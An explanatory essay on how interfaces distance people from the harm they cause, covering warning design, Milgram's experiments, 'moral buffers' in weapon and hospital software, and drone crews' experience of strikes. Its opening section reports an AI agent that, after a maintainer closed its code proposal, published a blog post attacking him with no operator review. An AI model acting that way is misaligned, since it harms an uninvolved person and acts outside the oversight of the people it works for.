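# Interface designs that bring people closer to the consequences of their actions

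## What distance an interface creates, and how designs try to close it

Much of the harm people do to one another now happens through a screen. A doctor orders the wrong drug on a hospital computer, a drone crew fires at a figure on a video feed, or a stranger types an insult under somebody's photograph. The person acting often sees little of the person affected. Designers and psychologists have tried to increase moral proximity, which is how directly a person perceives, and feels answerable for, the effects of an action on others. They do this by changing either what the screen shows or what the user must do before an action goes through.

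An incident from February 2026 illustrates how low moral proximity can fall. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. According to Willison (2026), it began when an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement, Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The account was run by an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or sending messages.

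The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the whole thing a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) quotes the operator's account at length. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to keep a blog, which the operator could read instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. After the complaints came in, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional", and the agent kept running for six days after the post.

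The operator's account is unverified. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post by itself, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent. If the operator's account is right, a person set off a public attack on a named stranger without reading it before it was published.

### Why distance makes harm easier

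Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts from the observation that most people hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. That brake works only when something activates it. Moral disengagement is Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-blame so that they can act against their own standards. They can redescribe the act as worthy or harmless, play down their own part in it, ignore or shrink its consequences, or think less of the victim. Two of these are easy to read into the operator's statement, where an attack becomes an experiment and the decision to publish belongs to the agent. (People also say such things afterwards as plain excuses, so the statement is weak evidence of what the operator felt at the time.)

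Screens matter most for how people perceive the consequences of their actions. Bandura argues that people find it easier to harm others when they cannot see the suffering and when the act is remote from its effects in space and time. His main evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give electric shocks to a "learner" played by an actor. Obedience fell as the learner's pain became more evident and personal. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that refusals ranged from 35 percent when the learner was out of all contact to 70 percent when the learner was in sight. Cummings calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets users distance themselves ethically from what they do.

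Milgram's arrangements changed several things at once, including what participants saw, heard and had to do with their hands. Later experiments separate these factors somewhat. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment by Rutchick and colleagues in which participants operated a machine that they believed killed ladybugs. Those in the same room as the insects killed fewer than those who worked remotely. Among the remote participants, it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was in another room or another state. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. If so, designers could make users feel closer to the people they affect by changing what users perceive, even though they cannot move them physically closer.

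*Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments, with about 200 people each, that tested whether a screen alone can make people more selfish. In every round, participants saw a partner's face, either clear or blurred into coarse tiles, and decided how to split $2 with that partner. The researchers then paid out one round in real money. Blurred partners got 14 cents less when each participant saw only clear or only blurred photographs, and 29 cents less when the same participant saw both kinds. After a 30-second video call with a live blurring filter, the gap was 17 cents. Across the three experiments, the researchers estimated that blurring increased selfishness by roughly 15 percent.

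Participants in those experiments also split $2 between a partner and the World Food Programme. Blurring the partner's face should have favored the charity, but it did so only in the second experiment. It made no difference in the first and moved money toward the blurred partner in the third. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. So a visible face seems to restrain people from taking for themselves, but its effect on a choice between two deserving parties is unclear.

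Proximity may also be a weak influence in general. *Moral intensity*, a review of 125 empirical papers on ethical decisions, found only a weak connection between proximity and people's ethical awareness, judgment, intention and behavior. The size of the consequences and social agreement about the act had more consistent effects. The people a designer most wants to restrain may also be the hardest to influence. *Replication of Changing Hearts and Minds?* (2024) re-analyzed an online experiment with 5,800 participants and confirmed that messages meant to humanize a group have less effect on people who already dislike it.

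### Four kinds of design

A victim-salient display shows the person or animal that an action will affect, such as through a face, a name or live video. A taxi app might put the driver's name and photograph above the button that cancels the ride. Confirmation friction is any extra step, delay or effort between deciding on an action and carrying it out. The most familiar example is the box that asks whether you really want to empty the trash. A consequence preview shows what an action will do before the user takes it. A mail program might show that a reply is about to reach 412 people. An accountability prompt asks the user to sign, explain or justify a choice, usually where others can see it. An example is the "reason for purchase" box on an expense form that a manager will read.

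Real products combine these approaches. A mail program that shows the number of recipients and then requires a second click uses both a preview and friction. If this warning reduces embarrassing replies, it takes another trial to find out whether the number or the extra click caused the reduction.

### From noticing to less harm

All of these designs rely on the same chain of events. The user notices the design, feels or understands something because of it, and decides differently, which reduces harm. Computer security researchers use a more detailed version of this chain for warnings. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) treats a warning as a message that leads to behavior only after the recipient processes it in several steps. A post in Communications of the ACM reduces these to four steps: the person sees the warning, understands it, believes it, and has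 a motive to act on it.

Losses compound along such a chain. If each of four links works 70 percent of the time, given that the one before it worked, the whole chain works about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). A design fails if any one link fails, however good the rest is. Shambaugh's photograph on a screen, for example, would have had no effect on an operator who had arranged not to look at it.

This is why evidence for an early link cannot replace evidence about the last one. Researchers can easily ask users whether a display made them feel more empathy or take more care, and the answers are often encouraging. But what people say about themselves can easily differ from what they do. Schaffhauser (2014), in *Research: People Ignore Security Warnings through Habit*, reported on an experiment at Brigham Young University whose participants said they cared about keeping their computers secure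 but didn't act that way.

In a more harmful example, electronic highway signs in Texas displayed the year's death toll, as in "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads", in the hope of making drivers more careful. Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, note that drivers believe such figures make safety messages more effective. But crashes rose by 4.5 percent over the 10 kilometers of road after a sign, according to the published version of the study, which the University of Toronto summarizes in *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find*. Hall and Madsen estimate that the messages cause 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas.

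Their explanation is that a shocking number takes up attention that drivers need for the road. Consistent with this, the increase was in collisions between vehicles, which can happen when a driver drifts out of a lane, and it was larger where the displayed toll was higher. On quiet roads, or when the toll was low, the signs seem to have helped. The signs did harm because they affected drivers emotionally, as intended, and a survey of drivers' feelings would not have revealed that harm.

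### Caring more and knowing more

Suppose a personnel clerk is about to send a dismissal letter to one of two employees named J. Novak, and the screen shows the recipient's photograph. The clerk may see that this is the wrong Novak and stop. This is an informational effect, because the user learns something needed to avoid a mistake, whether or not they care more. If it is the right Novak, the clerk might look at the face and soften a brutal letter. The effect is then motivational, because the design works by making the user care more about the person affected.

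Both count as success, but they call for different designs, and an experiment can tell them apart. One group of clerks sees the photograph, and another sees something that identifies the employee equally well without a face, such as a department and job title in large type. If both groups catch the same number of misdirected letters, the face added nothing beyond identification. The reverse test shows people faces when there is no error to avoid. Köbis and colleagues in effect ran this test, because their participants were dividing money with strangers, so the clear faces probably changed their motivation. The kinds of harm that decline also help distinguish the two, since information should reduce slips that the user would regret but do little about harm that the user intends.

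An accountability prompt can reduce errors even when users see no potential victim. Cummings cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results in a computerized flight simulator made fewer errors caused by trusting the automation. There were no passengers, so sympathy for them can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that people who expected to explain themselves checked more.

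The false missile alert in Hawaii shows how a design can fail when it doesn't give users the information they lack. Wiley (2018) reconstructed the events for the US communications regulator in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. On the morning of January 13, 2018, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the terminal reported hearing only that sentence. The officer picked the template for a live alert, and the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer believed missiles were on their way and clicked yes. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

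The confirmation question had the same wording for tests and real alerts, and the box did not show the alert's text again. Whether a preview of the consequences would have prevented the false alert depends on what the officer believed, which investigators could not establish because the officer refused to speak to them. An officer who thought this was a drill and chose the wrong template would have stopped at a line stating that every phone in Hawaii was about to sound. But the same line would have made an officer who believed the missiles were real more certain about sending the alert. That officer needed to know that it was an exercise, which the others in the room knew. The agency afterwards required two officers to validate every alert and test.

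### Ritual, and the measurements that expose it

A ritual here means a step that users perform, and may find meaningful, but that does not change the harm done. The Hawaiian prompt looks like one, but a single failure does not prove it, since officers may have read the question on other days and backed out of a real mistake. Finding out would require counting how often that happened.

Studies of these designs should count outcomes, such as misdirected letters or crashes, preferably in ordinary use. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* points out that people are more likely to expose themselves to risk in a laboratory experiment than in daily life, so their response to a warning in the lab can mislead, in either direction, about what they would do when real losses are at stake.

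The count also needs a comparison. Organizations tend to install a safeguard after an unusually bad month, and the next month will usually be better even if the safeguard does nothing, because extreme results are partly due to chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes useless safeguards look effective. The best protection is a randomized trial, which assigns the design by chance so that, on average, the groups differ in nothing else. Researchers often express the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the bad outcome with the design divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 10 of 100 orders go wrong without a prompt and 5 of 100 go wrong with it, the odds are 10 to 90 and 5 to 95, and the odds ratio is 0.47.

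Without a randomized experiment, a lucky feature of the setting can sometimes provide nearly as good evidence. Highway signs tend to show death tolls when there is no more urgent message to display, which is when the roads are safer, so a simple comparison would have made the tolls look better than they were. Texas, however, scheduled the toll for one week in each month, so Hall and Madsen could compare the same stretch of road, at the same hour and on the same weekday, between that week and the rest of the month. They also looked for the same pattern in the years before the campaign, and on the road leading up to a sign, where drivers had not yet read it, and found no significant effect in either case.

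People may respond less to a signal as they see it repeatedly (habituation), in which case a two-week trial will overstate its long-term effect. Hall and Madsen had more than five years of data and found that the signs' harmful effect did not fade. People also did not drive more safely in the days after the signs changed back.

A final problem is false alarms, which are easy to underrate when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a warning catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly interrupts 5 percent of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then 1,000 actions produce about 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about one warning in 56 is right. The other 55 waste users' time and lead them to abandon some harmless actions, and users may well learn to dismiss the correct warning along with the rest.

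## Weapon control interfaces and the moral buffer

The term "moral buffer" comes from writing about weapon design. Mary Cummings, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which concerns weapons so autonomous that they need a person only when the goal changes. Her 2006 article extends the idea to hospitals and other places where software helps make decisions that can harm people.

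### How an interface becomes a buffer

The argument begins with remoteness. By 2006 the US military had missiles that could hit a target more than 1,000 miles away, and it was developing weapons that operators could redirect in flight within minutes. Older missiles had required months of planning. Cummings worries that people will use the new ones without the same deliberation, because they know that someone may die but see nothing that would make them feel it. She cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers in hand-to-hand combat often refuse to kill, while virtually nobody refuses to fire from far away. (This is a loose comparison, since a bomber crew and an infantryman differ in much besides distance.)

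Automation also gives people an authority to defer to. They tend to accept a computer's solution and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. They also tend to treat the computer as if it had a will of its own, especially when it acts by itself and shows little of what it is doing. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight computers. In one set of interviews that Cummings cites, 29 computer science students seemed to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

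The last step in Cummings's argument is that users feel less responsible. People make less effort in a group than alone, and she suggests that the computer becomes another member of the group, one the user can partly blame. This step has the least support. Cummings says the subject needs far more research, and she gives no measurements of how responsible weapon operators feel.

Cummings distinguishes moral buffers from Bandura's moral disengagement, which people do in their own minds. A soldier, for example, can call the enemy vermin without any technology. A moral buffer is an artifact or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who did what. Cummings calls buffers "conduits" for moral disengagement. On this account, a buffer can exist before anyone wants an excuse, and a designer can remove it without changing anyone's character.

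### What Milgram's conditions support

Cummings relies heavily on Milgram's obedience experiments, but her figure of 70 percent refusals with the learner in sight needs correcting. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the results of Milgram's 23 conditions. When the learner was in the same room, 60 percent of participants refused. The figure rose to 70 percent when participants had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate.

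| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Learner in another room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Participant holds learner's hand on the plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |
| Another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 62.5% |
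| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 97.5% |

Her 35 percent figure is also slightly off, because the learner in that condition was not completely out of contact. According to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped responding after 315. In a pilot study with no sound, every participant went to the maximum voltage.

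For designers, the relevant comparison is between hearing the learner and being in the same room, because a screen can supply sight and sound but can't reproduce having to hold the learner's hand down. Refusals rose by 22.5 percentage points between those two conditions, less than the 35 points implied by Cummings's figures.

Milgram also ran these conditions at different times, so something other than distance may explain part of the gap. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a better-controlled test by Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, who randomly assigned 160 people to four seating arrangements. With the learner in the room, 29 percent refused at some point, compared with 12.5 percent when the learner was elsewhere. The experiment ended at 150 volts for ethical reasons, which probably kept refusals low. Proximity still had an effect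 in this milder version, though a smaller one than in Milgram's.

Milgram's other conditions bear more directly on automation. Nearly everyone carried on when they only read out the questions while somebody else gave the shocks, which fits Cummings's worry about operators who supervise a machine that does the firing. But when participants could choose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum, even though the learner was in another room. Distance was not enough to make people cruel without someone telling them to continue.

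Cummings applies Milgram's results to military decision makers who, she notes, are not subordinates "just following orders". Her argument therefore depends on the computer having the kind of authority the experimenter had. Milgram's data give some reason to doubt that it does, because the number of participants who obeyed fell from 25 to 15 out of 40 when the experimenter left and they had only recorded instructions. But a recording is a poor test of how people would respond to a targeting computer with a long record of being right.

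### Four examples

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The controllers believed that the aircraft was descending toward them when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. Cummings grants that designers could call this a usability problem, but the facts she gives don't support her claim that the real problem is deeper. Controllers who cared intensely about airline passengers could have made the same mistake with the same display, and showing the climb rate beside the aircraft's symbol might have prevented it.

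The Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. (Cummings dates this to 2004, but the Army report she cites is from 2003.) The displays were confusing and often wrong, the operators lacked training, and they had ten seconds to veto an automatic launch. Bad information again explains much of what happened, but the veto may also have created moral distance. If a weapon fires unless someone objects, nobody has to decide to kill, and an operator who does nothing can feel that the machine did the killing. Requiring the operator to approve each shot would make a person decide, but it would not have saved the airmen if the screen still showed a threat.

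Cummings criticizes a military planning tool whose help figure is a happy, cute dog. Any harm the dog does must come from making the work feel like a game, since it hides no facts from the planner. Cummings considers the defense that a friendly figure relieves stress, but replies that making such a task more fun is the wrong way to relieve it. She presents no evidence that the dog changes anyone's plans, though she may be right that it is in poor taste. Researchers could easily test its effect by giving two groups of planners the same exercise, one with the dog and one with a plain question mark, and comparing how many civilian deaths each group accepts.

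Cummings's strongest example comes from medicine. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation. Cummings fears that overworked staff who have often seen it give good advice will start to treat its recommendation as the default, and will tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off life support. The buffer would come from the computer's authority, with distance playing little part, since the patient may be in the next room.

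The APACHE score predicts outcomes for groups better than for individuals. If 100 patients each have a predicted 95 percent chance of dying, about five will live, but the score can't identify which five. A doctor who doesn't understand this lacks information that a clearer display could provide, but one who understands it and still follows the score to avoid the burden of deciding is using it as a moral buffer. Cummings describes this use as a risk and gives no case in which it happened.

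### Holding operators to account

If automation makes people feel less responsible, holding them accountable for their performance might reduce their errors. It did in a flight-simulator experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. In *Automation*, Skitka describes the group's simulated flight task in a related experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched gauges and pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

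Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions (errors of commission). Cummings, citing what appears to be the same experiment, writes that 39 of 40 participants "almost always" followed incorrect advice. That overstates the result, since they followed it about two-thirds of the time and only 23 percent followed all six wrong instructions. Overall, students gave 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it, so removing the automation to restore responsibility would have made these students less accurate.

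The 2000 experiment kept the automation and added accountability. Cummings reports that both kinds of error fell and overall task performance improved, but does not give the size of either effect.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable for their performance in flight scenarios had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and work more carefully. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so asking them once more to explain themselves adds little. Weapon crews resemble pilots more than students, so the result with pilots is the better guide.

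The nearest thing to a test on the use of force is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task. Their automated aid was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among students whom the experimenters held accountable. The sample was small, and no lives were at stake. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that it is also unknown how long such effects last.

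These experiments measured mistakes, so they don't show whether accountability would restrain an operator who identifies the target correctly but gives too little thought to the people near it.

### Proposals for weapon interfaces

Cummings advises designers to avoid making weapon controls look like video games, and to involve as few people as possible in each decision so that nobody can leave the responsibility to others. After its false missile alert, Hawaii's emergency agency instead involved more people by requiring a second officer. A second person may catch a slip but also gives the first a reason to relax. In her later article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings treats human control mainly as an engineering question about which functions to give to people and which to machines.

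Other engineers use value-sensitive design, which treats values such as responsibility as requirements from the start. In one proposal for military systems, the operator and the machine assess the situation separately, so that the machine can flag facts the operator has missed. The two also divide the work in advance through explicit "working agreements". Eight navy officers tried these agreements in a study and liked them, particularly for decisions under time pressure. Their approval suggests that officers would accept the design, but it doesn't show whether the design would change whom they fire on.

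Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examines whether operators can monitor a weapon and stop it in time. This requires a usable interface and well-trained operators, both of which become harder to achieve as weapons rely more on machine learning. One response is a dashboard that shows part of how the AI reached its conclusion, but Puscas warns that such displays add complexity and can weaken human control. These measures address poor information, and an operator who understood the weapon perfectly could still feel nothing about the people it kills.

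Some recent writers do address conscience directly. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, asks planners, technologists and commanders to reflect on the human side of autonomous warfare. It expects troops to fight in good conscience because they will trust that their leaders considered the moral issues when designing the technology. That trust may spare them distress, but it also sounds a lot like a moral buffer, with leaders in place of the computer. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can remain responsible for autonomous systems if they use them as extensions of their own will. That argument concerns who is responsible, but operators can be fully responsible for a death without feeling responsible.

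No one seems to have tested any of these proposals on real decisions to use force. A simulation could at least compare how often operators misidentify targets with each design and, separately, how much harm to bystanders they knowingly accept, which is the measure that would reveal a moral buffer.

### The argument for distance

Defenders of remote weapons reply that stress and emotion can make targeting worse. Soldiers who fear for their lives may read ambiguous signs as threats. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and one explanation is that they feared the villagers were guerrillas in disguise. An operator thousands of miles away is in no physical danger and may have time to look again. Reminders of consequences can also distract people, as the Texas highway signs seem to have distracted drivers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed taking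 people out of the decision altogether.

This is a good argument against making weapon screens as upsetting as possible. It is weaker against Cummings, because being close to danger is different from being close to a victim. The soldiers at My Lai believed they were in danger and could also see the people they were killing. Fear may have distorted their judgment, and seeing the victims was not enough to stop them. Remote control removes both the fear and the sight of the victims, but a display could in principle restore the sight without the fear, as the video feeds of drone crews do.

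Too little stress is also a problem. People who have almost nothing to do become less alert and make worse decisions, and highly automated weapons can put their operators in that position. An operator who has spent hours watching an uneventful screen is poorly prepared to use a ten-second veto.

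## What drone crews see of the people they strike

Crews of large military drones are physically safe but see their victims up close. The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone flown by the American and British air forces, may sit in Nevada or Lincolnshire while the aircraft circles over Syria. A sensor operator works the camera and guides the missile. A mission intelligence coordinator talks to analysts and commanders elsewhere, many of whom watch the same live video. If seeing a person restrains someone about to kill them, it should restrain these crews.

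### Before, during and after a strike

Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with current and former members of Britain's Reaper squadrons and with their partners. Before a strike, crews may watch one man for days, weeks or even months to learn his "pattern of life" and make sure they kill the right person. One pilot described knowing when a target ate, drove to the mosque and relieved himself outdoors. The video also showed the man playing with his children and helping his wife.

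The sensor operator has to keep watching the target during the strike to guide the missile. Lee sat behind one who held his breath for the half minute a Hellfire missile took to reach an Islamic State fighter on a motorcycle. "My heart's beating out of my chest!" he said afterwards. Almost all crew members described surges of adrenaline, although these weakened over time for some.

The crew then stays to assess the damage. Bomber pilots of earlier eras dropped their bombs and flew away, as *The War You Never Leave* (2025) points out, but drone crews watch people carry off the wounded and gather bodies into blankets. Lee's pilot had seen a target's wife and children react when people brought them his body.

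Reaper crews see their targets in close detail from very far away, which Lee calls the distance paradox. In the First World War, the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. By the Second World War, bombers flew as high as 25,000 feet, too high for anyone to make out a person, and by 2003 British aircrew had a missile they could fire from more than 500 kilometers away. Reaper crews are farther from their targets than any of these, yet at full magnification their view is similar to McCudden's. Lee cites Dave Blair and Karen House, who argue that what matters is the crew's attachment to the target, which grows with the sharpness of the picture and the time spent watching. The attachment is one-sided because the target doesn't know the crew exists.

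Drone crews use distancing language even when they have a close view, such as "squirter" for a person who runs from a blast. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, describes a sensor operator it calls Tom, whose crew saw a squirter leave a house that Tom had just hit. When they looked more closely, they saw a wounded person carrying a toddler who was not moving.

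### What the health studies found

The US military has studied how this work affects crews for well over a decade. A 2013 study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or counseling cases per 1,000 pilots each year, compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. But a larger share of the drone pilots had a history of mental health problems or had deployed at least three times. After adjustment for these and other differences, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the others (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), which is not a clear difference.

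That comparison is weaker evidence about video than it seems. Only 82 of the 709 had flown nothing but drones and never deployed, and most of the rest had piloted crewed aircraft in a war zone. Pilots also have a strong reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis grounds them, typically for six months to a year. Norrholm and colleagues conclude from a literature review that drone crews have more psychiatric symptoms in general than crews of conventional aircraft, but the adjusted figures for pilots don't show this.

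In Air Force medical records up to June 2019, pilots of both drones and crewed aircraft had fewer mental health diagnoses than airmen in other jobs. The other drone crew members, who include sensor operators, had a 32 percent higher rate of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than airmen in other jobs. The sensor operators' closer attention to the picture might explain this, but so might a greater willingness to report symptoms. But a survey by Bufford and colleagues, cited in Norrholm's review, found that sensor operators were more common in its psychologically healthy group.

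*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) describes an online survey of 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. About 44 of them (6.15 percent) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Participants were more likely to meet the criteria if they had more often watched enemy forces kill civilian bystanders, or had more often felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. It made no difference whether they had foreseen the risk to the bystanders. Those who worked 51 or more hours a week were also more likely to meet the criteria.

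US Army drone operators seem to be at lower risk of PTSD than other soldiers. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers, including 2,856 drone operators, from 2012 to 2014. After adjustment for combat experience and other factors, the operators' risk of a PTSD diagnosis was 34 percent lower. They were also 35 percent less likely to fill in a screening questionnaire, and among soldiers who did, the operators' scores did not differ significantly from the rest. These results are reassuring about the job as a whole, but many of the other soldiers had fought on the ground, and most Army drones are used for scouting rather than strikes.

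Intelligence analysts usually don't fire weapons, but military psychologists who worked inside Air Force intelligence units found that analysts' exposure to disturbing events rivaled or exceeded that of a sample of special operations forces. Analysts who had seen American or civilian casualties, or enemy atrocities, had more post-traumatic stress, and some had other problems that standard PTSD screening may miss. Lee quotes an Air Force surgeon's report that nearly one in five imagery analysts had witnessed a rape in the past year.

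Some of these problems are moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral standards. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from about 370 drone personnel on 16 types of combat event that they might have witnessed remotely. The events they had witnessed were related to moral injury about twice as strongly as support from colleagues and leaders was. Events that involved noncombatants or a feeling of responsibility mattered most.

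The questionnaire's design may partly explain that result. Its questions cover events that people thought were wrong, including things that others did, so someone who has watched more civilians die will tend to score higher whatever their state of mind. The strongest relationships were with the questions about witnessing such events. The link between good leadership and fewer feelings of betrayal is less circular, though people who feel betrayed may also judge their leaders more harshly.

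Much of crews' distress has little to do with victims. In a survey of more than 800 drone personnel between 2009 and 2011, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the researchers traced this stress more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. Otto and Webber cite figures showing that a third of crew members on the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 19.5 percent on the armed Predator and Reaper.

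Congress has ordered a larger study comparing drone crews and imagery analysts with conventional combat aircrew, covering moral injury as well as PTSD. The deadline is December 2026, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026).

### Whether crews strike less

None of these health studies counted the strikes that crews called off or the bystanders they spared, and distress is a poor substitute for such a count. The events most closely tied to symptoms are bystander deaths, where restraint had already failed, and killings by the other side, which the crew's restraint could not have prevented. A crew could be distressed by every one of these deaths and still fire as often as a crew that felt nothing.

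A few crew members describe refusing to kill. Two of Lee's interviewees reached a point where they could no longer do it, even when the target was a confirmed enemy fighter and the strike was legal. One crew member, Jake, had to choose which of two men to hit because a single missile could not reach both, and he asked himself what right he had to decide which would live another sixty years. Lee considers such cases rare. He also met an experienced crew member who felt "absolutely cold" during strikes and whose heart rate hardly changed.

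Abandoned strikes are much more common than refusals. Depending on the rules and on who is nearby, a Reaper crew may fire only once for every five or six times it begins seeking permission or is called in for a possible strike. Commanders, lawyers and the target's movements all affect that ratio, so attributing abandoned strikes to the video would require knowing how often crews with a poorer view would have fired in the same situations.

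Seeing people can also make crews want to strike. A crew member called Ross told Lee that the hard occasions were when the crew did not strike, perhaps because civilians were around, and had to "leave a threat out there". Many of the crew members thought of themselves as protectors of the soldiers and civilians on their screens. One sensor operator came back from a school trip with children and, 18 hours later, watched a beheading he could not stop. A crew that sees the enemy's captives as well as the enemy's children sympathises with both, which gives it reasons both to strike and to hold back. Participants in Köbis's experiments with blurred faces faced a milder form of this problem when they had to choose between two deserving recipients.

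Casualty figures from Afghanistan do not suggest that a better view protects civilians. Larry Lewis, who had access to classified military data, found that drone engagements there in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft. Only the summary of his study is public, according to Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*. A fuller statement of the finding, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, adds that the number of casualties per incident was about the same for both. If an "incident" is a strike that harmed civilians, drones harmed civilians more often but in similar numbers each time.

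Lewis's comparison was not an experiment. Commanders may have sent drones and jets on different missions, with drones perhaps striking targets closer to civilians. Drone strikes also rose dramatically during the period, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), and crews may have been less experienced as a result. The Council on Foreign Relations roughly estimated that drone strikes were thirty times more likely to kill a civilian, but it had to average conflicting counts of the dead and combine data from several wars. These numbers show that a detailed view was not enough to make drones the safer weapon, but not that video makes crews careless. Lewis put more weight on whether a military investigates civilian deaths properly and uses the results in training and planning.

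The rules for strikes probably affect civilian deaths more than what crews see on video. Connecting Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, based on more than two dozen interviews and on leaked drone footage from 2019, reports that civilian deaths in Afghanistan rose sharply after the first Trump administration loosened those rules. Crews could still see the people below. Other things in the war changed over the same period, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, but it suggests that loosening them easily overrode whatever restraint the video provided.

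### Knowing more, or only feeling sure

The best argument for video is that it gives people more information. A crew with time to look again can hold fire when a child walks into the blast area. Analysts and commanders can check the crew's judgment because they see the same picture, and squadrons replay strikes at morning briefings. One veteran told Lee that "you can't hide things". But an audience can also distract a crew at a critical moment, and Lee cites experimental research on how worrying about the consequences uses up attention.

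But a camera shows what people are doing much better than it shows who they are. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a Predator crew mistook two civilian vehicles, and then a third that joined them, for a Taliban convoy. An American helicopter attacked all three, causing dozens of civilian casualties. In other cases, US forces killed Afghans who seemed to be burying bombs but were digging drainage ditches. More detail can make such mistakes worse if each new movement seems to confirm what the crew already believes.

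A crew that mistakes civilians for insurgents before a strike may still see dead insurgents when it looks at the bodies afterwards. It then has no reason to feel guilty and no chance to learn from the mistake. In July 2008, American airstrikes in Deh Bala hit people walking to a wedding, and the military insisted that it had killed fighters until villagers found and identified the bodies.

Video also has physical limits. The camera magnifies a small patch of ground, so someone can approach unseen from outside the picture, and a Reaper takes about two seconds to respond to its pilot. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on world politics, treats such features of the weapon as less important than how people use it.

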